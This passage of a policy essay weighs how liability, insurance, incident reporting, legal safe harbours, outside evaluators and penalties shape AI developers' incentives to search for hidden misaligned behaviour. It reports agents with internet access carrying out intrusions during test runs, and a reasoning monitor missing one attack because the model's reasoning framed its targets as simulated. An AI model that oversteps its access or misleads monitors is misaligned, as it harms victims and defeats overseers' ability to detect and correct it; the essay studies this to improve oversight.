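Liability insurance also weakens the incentive to search, because the insurer pays most of the damages that a fix would avoid. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that it is typically greater when a policy covers harm to other people than when it covers harm to policyholders, who have their own reasons to avoid being hurt.

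Suppose the developer with a 90% chance of fixing the fault has a policy that pays 90% of ordinary damages but no punitive damages. Some states, including California, do not let insurers cover punitive damages. The developer's expected saving from the search falls from $18 million to $1.8 million, while its expected costs remain $7 million. A 25% premium discount would cover the $5.2 million gap only if the premium were above about $21 million, and a 40% discount only if it were above $13 million.

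Trout and colleagues think the cyber market shows that insurers can reduce losses. They compare the loss ratios of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States, meaning the share of premiums each group pays out in claims and defence costs. The best quarter of these groups consistently had loss ratios more than 20% lower than the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's data until it pays).

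This is weak evidence that the best insurers made their customers safer. The comparison sorts insurers by their results, so some would look better by luck even if all 20 were equally skilled. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by raising prices or turning away risky customers. Trout and colleagues reply that accurate pricing alone cannot explain the gap, and cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. But the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with.

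Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more sceptical. They argue that most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry because they can't measure a customer's security well. Insurers rely on questionnaires, which may show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. An insurer that is stricter risks losing customers to its competitors. Insurers also lack good evidence about which safeguards work, partly because the lawyers they provide after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place.

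The American government had hoped for more from cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand it, believing it would spread good security practices. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, also by Schwarcz and Wolff, points out that Congress did not pass a broader law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

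AI insurance may avoid one problem with cyber insurance, which can encourage crime because criminals know that insured victims are more likely to pay a ransom. Misaligned behaviour does not involve a criminal who could respond to that incentive. But insurers will probably find hidden behaviour harder to assess than weak passwords. Rewarding a search for it is also harder than rewarding backups or tight permissions, because a developer that looks hard and reports a fault may face a higher premium than one that never looked. Insurers would have to base the discount on the quality of the search rather than on whether it found a fault.

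### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's review in July 2026 shows that a developer will sometimes search for hidden behaviour even when doing so creates legal risk. Because of the search, victims that had noticed nothing gained possible claims against the company. Anthropic also published an unusually frank account of its mistakes, writing in its July report that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A plaintiff could use this as strong evidence that the company had failed to take precautions.

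In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found test runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including one with a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious as the four. But it may have missed some. When Anthropic used the known incidents to test new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated.

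Anthropic's search is hard to attribute to liability. The company began it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when some of the intrusions were already months old. By then a failure to look would have seemed careless, and Anthropic's reputation for safety was also at stake. The case suggests that developers search when a competitor's accident makes ignorance hard to defend. Nobody outside the industry can distinguish developers that searched and kept quiet from those that never searched.

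### Four remedies

The table applies four remedies to the developer with only a 30% chance of fixing what it finds. The assumed sums are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Benefit of searching | Cost of searching | Would the developer choose to search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $6 million | $31 million | No |
| Mandatory incident reports | Each fault found leads to $20 million in further claims | $6 million | $39 million | No |
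| Legal protection for disclosure | No extra damages for knowing | $6 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Outside evaluators with a right of access | The search happens anyway | $6 million | $31 million | No, but it has no choice |
| Penalty for not testing | Not searching costs $30 million on average | $36 million | $31 million | Yes |

Mandatory reports would give insurers and other developers information that companies rarely volunteer. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will share near-misses that could hurt their reputations unless the law requires it. But a duty that applies only to incidents a company has discovered, as California's does, makes discovery more expensive. In the easier case, with a 90% chance of a fix, the developer would net $3 million from searching under such a duty, instead of $11 million.

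Legal protection would directly address the disincentive to investigate, but it would need careful drafting. If a developer could disclose a fault, keep selling the agent and never face punitive damages, the law would reward the conduct that those damages are meant to deter. A safer law would protect only the report, and only if the developer promptly warned its customers and limited what the agent could do. American federal courts already have a similar rule that stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove earlier negligence, though it generally doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repairs.

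Trout and colleagues suggest an anonymous reporting scheme run by a government standards body, modelled on NASA's system for aviation safety. The scheme could work well for the thousands of businesses that use agents. Anonymity would protect the largest developers much less, because there are so few of them and their incidents are easy to recognise.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who submit to certification by a private body should receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The proposal doesn't cover misaligned behaviour. If a legislature extended the protection to misaligned behaviour, D would fall along with K, and developers would have less reason to fix what they found.

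Outside evaluators are useful because they can search for hidden behaviour whether or not the developer would profit from the search. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. But Anthropic chose to grant this access and could refuse it next time, so evaluators would need a legal right of access to examine a developer that had something to hide. Illinois's planned audits may not fill this gap, because an auditor can approve a company's safety plan without searching its records for misconduct.

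A penalty for not testing gives companies a financial reason to look for hidden behaviour. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose incidents of such behaviour. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired competent, independent investigators. However, these penalties would apply only after a plaintiff had won, and many victims of hidden behaviour never sue.

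A penalty could also encourage token searches. Suppose a developer could avoid the $30 million penalty with a search that costs $200,000 and has a 2% chance of finding anything. That search would leave the developer $28.7 million better off than not searching, compared with $5 million for the thorough search. Ramakrishnan's condition that the investigators be competent and independent would help, but somebody must still judge their work. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

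The remedies work better together. If legal protection halved the extra damages for knowing about a fault, the cost of the thorough search would fall from $31 million to $17 million, and the expected penalty needed to make that search worthwhile would fall from $25 million to $11 million. Outside evaluators could check that the developer had not bought the $200,000 search instead.
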